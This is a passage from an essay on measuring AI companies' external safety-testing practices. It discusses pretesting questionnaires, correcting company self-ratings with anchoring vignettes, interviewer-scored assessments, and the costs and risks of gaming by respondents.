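The message in step 2 matters because an employee can change a question while passing it on, as Dogwood's analyst did. Researchers should decide the right answers to the borderline cases before the first interview. If a participant disagrees with one of those answers, the researchers should reword the definition and test it again. They might ignore a rare misreading in a survey of thousands of businesses, but with only ten companies, one misreading affects a tenth of the results.

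### Pretesting when there are only about ten companies

One ordinary round of interviews could include every company the survey is meant to cover. If one of ten companies would misread an item, interviewing five at random will miss the problem half the time. Interviewing all ten will catch it, as long as the interviewer notices the misreading and meets the employee who will fill in the real form. But companies also learn from the interviews what the surveyors are looking for, and their staff may feel they have already given the survey enough of their time. It therefore makes sense to interview other people first and save these companies for a nearly finished draft.

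Former staff who arranged outside tests or completed questionnaires at these companies know the vocabulary and the internal pressures. They no longer have the records, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from describing real contracts. Researchers could give them a file on an invented company, with a contract, an access log and some emails, and ask them to complete the form from it. The researchers would know the right answers because they wrote the file, but they would not learn whether real companies keep such records.

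Smaller developers outside the index are easier to recruit, and interviewing them can show whether the definitions make sense to people who build models. But one person at a start-up may do the work that a large company divides among its policy, research and legal teams, so these interviews reveal little about what happens to a question as it moves between departments.

That requires at least one large company willing to let several people take part. Its policy analyst, head of safety research, lawyer and contracts manager could each complete the form alone. Mikkelsen and Parker note in *Designing Survey Questionnaires*, a guide to surveying public servants, that colleagues' perceptions of management practices are often only weakly correlated. If the four colleagues gave different numbers of days for the same tester, either the question would be unclear or the records would be scattered.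 Agreement would be less informative, because all four may have misread the question in the same way.

Outside testers also know the terms of these contracts. Apollo Research, which three companies named in 2026, and one of those companies could separately complete items 3 to 7 for the same piece of work. A mismatch would show that they count days or understand publication rights differently. But the tester might need the company's permission and might hesitate to contradict a client.

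The last opportunity comes after the survey, when an interviewer can go through each returned form with the person who completed it. Bavdaž and colleagues point out that people who answer recurring business surveys tend to keep notes on where they found the data and how they adjusted it, so they can often reconstruct what they did. This debriefing comes too late to improve that year's form, but it can still correct answers before anyone publishes a grade.

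None of these methods helps much with companies that refuse to cooperate. The four companies that did not return the 2026 survey would probably decline an interview too. Bavdaž and colleagues recommend documenting recruitment and considering how refusals affect the findings. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer, so researchers would want early participants to include former staff of other Chinese companies, or smaller Chinese developers.

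### Asking companies to rate described cases

Some questions still require judgement, such as "How extensive was the independent external testing of this model, from 0 to 10?" Respondents can also rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases, on the same scale they use for their own model. Because everyone rates the same cases, differences in those ratings show who is generous and who is strict.

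King and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2002 with surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. They asked how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, yet they reported less say than the Chinese did. Respondents also rated how much say five invented people had in getting clean drinking water, which they all lacked. The one with the least influence could not vote, thought nobody in government cared and suffered in silence. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of the invented people, Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

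For external testing, companies could rate three cases:

- *Case A*: a paid firm tests the public version of a model for two days, and the developer decides whether to publish the findings.
- *Case B*: the firm has ten days with the filters off, and the developer can remove text from its report.
- *Case C*: the firm has 20 days with a version that rarely refuses, and can publish once the developer has checked for confidential details.

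The simplest correction replaces a company's own rating with its place among the cases. A company scores 1 if it rated itself below A, 2 if level with A, 3 if between A and B, and so on up to 7 if above C. In general, *J* cases give 2*J* + 1 possible scores. Suppose Alder and Cedar rate themselves 7 and 4, as in the earlier example, and Birch rates everyone harshly, including itself.

| Company | Own rating | Case A | Case B | Case C | Corrected score |
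|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 7 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Birch | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cedar | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Alder ranks first and Cedar last when the organisations rate themselves. After correction, Birch ranks first and Alder and Cedar tie, which matches their contracts.

King and colleagues also give a version for ratings on a continuous scale:

corrected level = (own rating − rating of A) ÷ (rating of B − rating of A).

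This sets case A at 0 and case B at 1. Alder gets (7 − 5) ÷ (8 − 5) and Cedar gets (4 − 2) ÷ (5 − 2), both about 0.67, while Birch gets 2. The formula removes each company's intercept and loading, but it assumes that the ratings contain no error. If Alder had carelessly rated case B 7 instead of 8, its corrected level would rise from 0.67 to 1. Such errors tend to average out across hundreds of respondents, but not when each company returns one form.

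Companies may also rate two cases the same or rank them in an unexpected order, as *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes individuals doing. If Alder gave itself, A and B each a 7, its corrected score could be 2, 3 or 4.

### When the correction fails

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that respondents judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the invented cases. Vignette equivalence means that, apart from random error, everyone understands a case as describing the same level of what is being measured.

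Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their own mobility and mental functioning. The researchers used measurements such as walking speed and memory tests as an independent guide to people's health. Their main tests rejected both assumptions for mobility and for mental functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, which covers eight countries in Africa and Asia, found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries.

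Self-interest threatens response consistency. Bago d'Uva and colleagues give the example of people out of work, who may have financial reasons to understate their own health but no reason to understate a stranger's. A company has a similar reason to rate only itself generously. If Cedar rated the three cases as before but raised its own rating from 4 to 6, its corrected score would rise from 3 to 5, and it would wrongly overtake Alder. The correction can't remove this inflation because it adjusts only for a standard that a company applies to everyone, including itself.

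Researchers could look for such flattery by adapting an experiment in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, by Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues. People described and rated their own health, and in a later interview saw vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. Surveyors could turn Alder's answers about days, safeguards and publication into an anonymous case and ask Alder to rate it a few months later. If Alder gave itself 7 but the anonymous case 5, it would be judging itself by an easier standard. Alder might recognise its own contract, though, which would weaken the test.

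Vignette equivalence is easier to check, at least roughly. If companies rank cases A, B and C in different orders, they don't understand them in the same way. Respondents can also fill in details that the writer left out. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) discusses surveys in which older people seemed to imagine the invented people as younger than themselves and judged them harshly. Correcting for these ratings made health appear not to decline with age, which is implausible. In an experiment with 1,765 Americans, making the invented person's age more prominent seemed to help. A start-up might likewise assume that case A describes a giant company and mark it down, so the cases should state the developer's size.

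More detail can also cause problems. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, which draws on a study of patients' quality of life, explains that precise descriptions help respondents all picture the same case but make it harder for them to see themselves in it. The study's vignettes had looked promising in a small set of interviews before the problems appeared.

The evidence closest to company questionnaires is more encouraging. In *Assessing Survey-Based Measurement of Personnel Red Tape With Anchoring Vignettes*, Pandey and Marlowe applied the method to local government informants' reports about their own organisations and concluded that it can make those reports more accurate. But King and colleagues designed the method to correct for differences in how people use a scale, not in what they think the question is about. If Alder counts a consultant's advice as testing,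 three vignettes won't reveal it, though the interviews might. For external testing, the counted facts should come first, and the rated cases should only supplement them.

### Letting trained interviewers give the scores

Interviewers can rate companies instead of having companies rate themselves. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007), interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in four countries and scored 18 practices from 1 to 5. They asked open questions, such as how the firm promoted its employees, and kept asking for examples until they could judge what it really did. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about each firm's performance, though they did know its name.

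To estimate the error, the researchers repeated the interview at 64 firms with a different manager and interviewer. The two overall scores correlated at 0.73, so about a quarter of the variation was error, compared with 45 per cent for the paired American plant managers who filled in a form. The comparison is loose because the two surveys covered different firms and scored them differently. For a single practice the share of error was 42 per cent, so one interview score for external testing would be much less dependable than an average over 18 topics. Some of the error was related to the manager's seniority and the time of the interview, with senior managers on Friday mornings getting the highest scores and junior managers on Monday afternoons the lowest.

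An interviewer could ask an AI company, "Tell me about the last time outsiders tested a model. What could they do on the first day?" The interviewer would then apply one standard to every company, so Alder's generosity and Cedar's strictness would matter much less. Interviewers differ in strictness too, but Bloom and Van Reenen's interviewers each conducted more than 50 interviews on average, enough to estimate and remove the differences. With ten companies, it would be better for two people to score every interview independently.

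Bloom and Van Reenen's secrecy would be harder to reproduce, because interviewers have heard of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies know that the index grades them. The university ethics committee accepted the deception partly because the results were confidential, which they wouldn't be in a public ranking. A company would also probably send a well-prepared spokesperson. Scorers could work from transcripts with company and model names removed, though they might still guess which company each transcript came from.

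Interviews usually cost $300 to $500 each, according to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021). At that rate, three interviews at each of ten companies would cost $9,000 to $15,000. The actual cost would be higher, because a small project can't spread the cost of training and supervision over thousands of calls.

### What the new form costs

The new form is long. A company with eight outside testers, as OpenAI and Meta each listed in 2026, would have to answer 57 items, many in several parts. The vignettes would make it longer still, and *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists longer surveys and extra effort among the method's main drawbacks. To shorten the form, the surveyors could ask for full details of only the three testers with the most days of access, and just the names of the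 rest. The form already leaves out limits on testers' queries, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all chose "elevated but capped" in 2026, an answer that could cover very different numbers.

More companies may refuse to answer. Contracts can forbid disclosing a fee, and lawyers who would approve a "yes" may object to a table of dates and powers. With only five respondents, losing one would remove a fifth of the answers. Letting companies report payments in broad ranges would help, as would letting them withhold one item and still answer the rest.

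New wording also makes answers hard to compare with those from earlier years. For one edition, the institute could ask its old question first and the new ones after it, so that the new definitions can't influence the old answer. Readers would then see what each company's "yes" covered that year, but they couldn't be sure it covered the same things in earlier years, when someone else may have completed the form.

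Finally, a detailed form shows companies what a good answer looks like. Bloom and Van Reenen hid their scoring grid from respondents because people tend to give the answers they think the interviewer wants. A company that reads case C could describe its own testing in the same words. Inventing numbers and dates is riskier because a tester or an auditor could contradict them, but a company can still arrange its practice to improve the numbers it reports. For example, it could leave a tester's account open for 30 days when the contract pays for only three days' work. The form would show 30 days of access, and only the tester's own count of days worked would reveal the difference.
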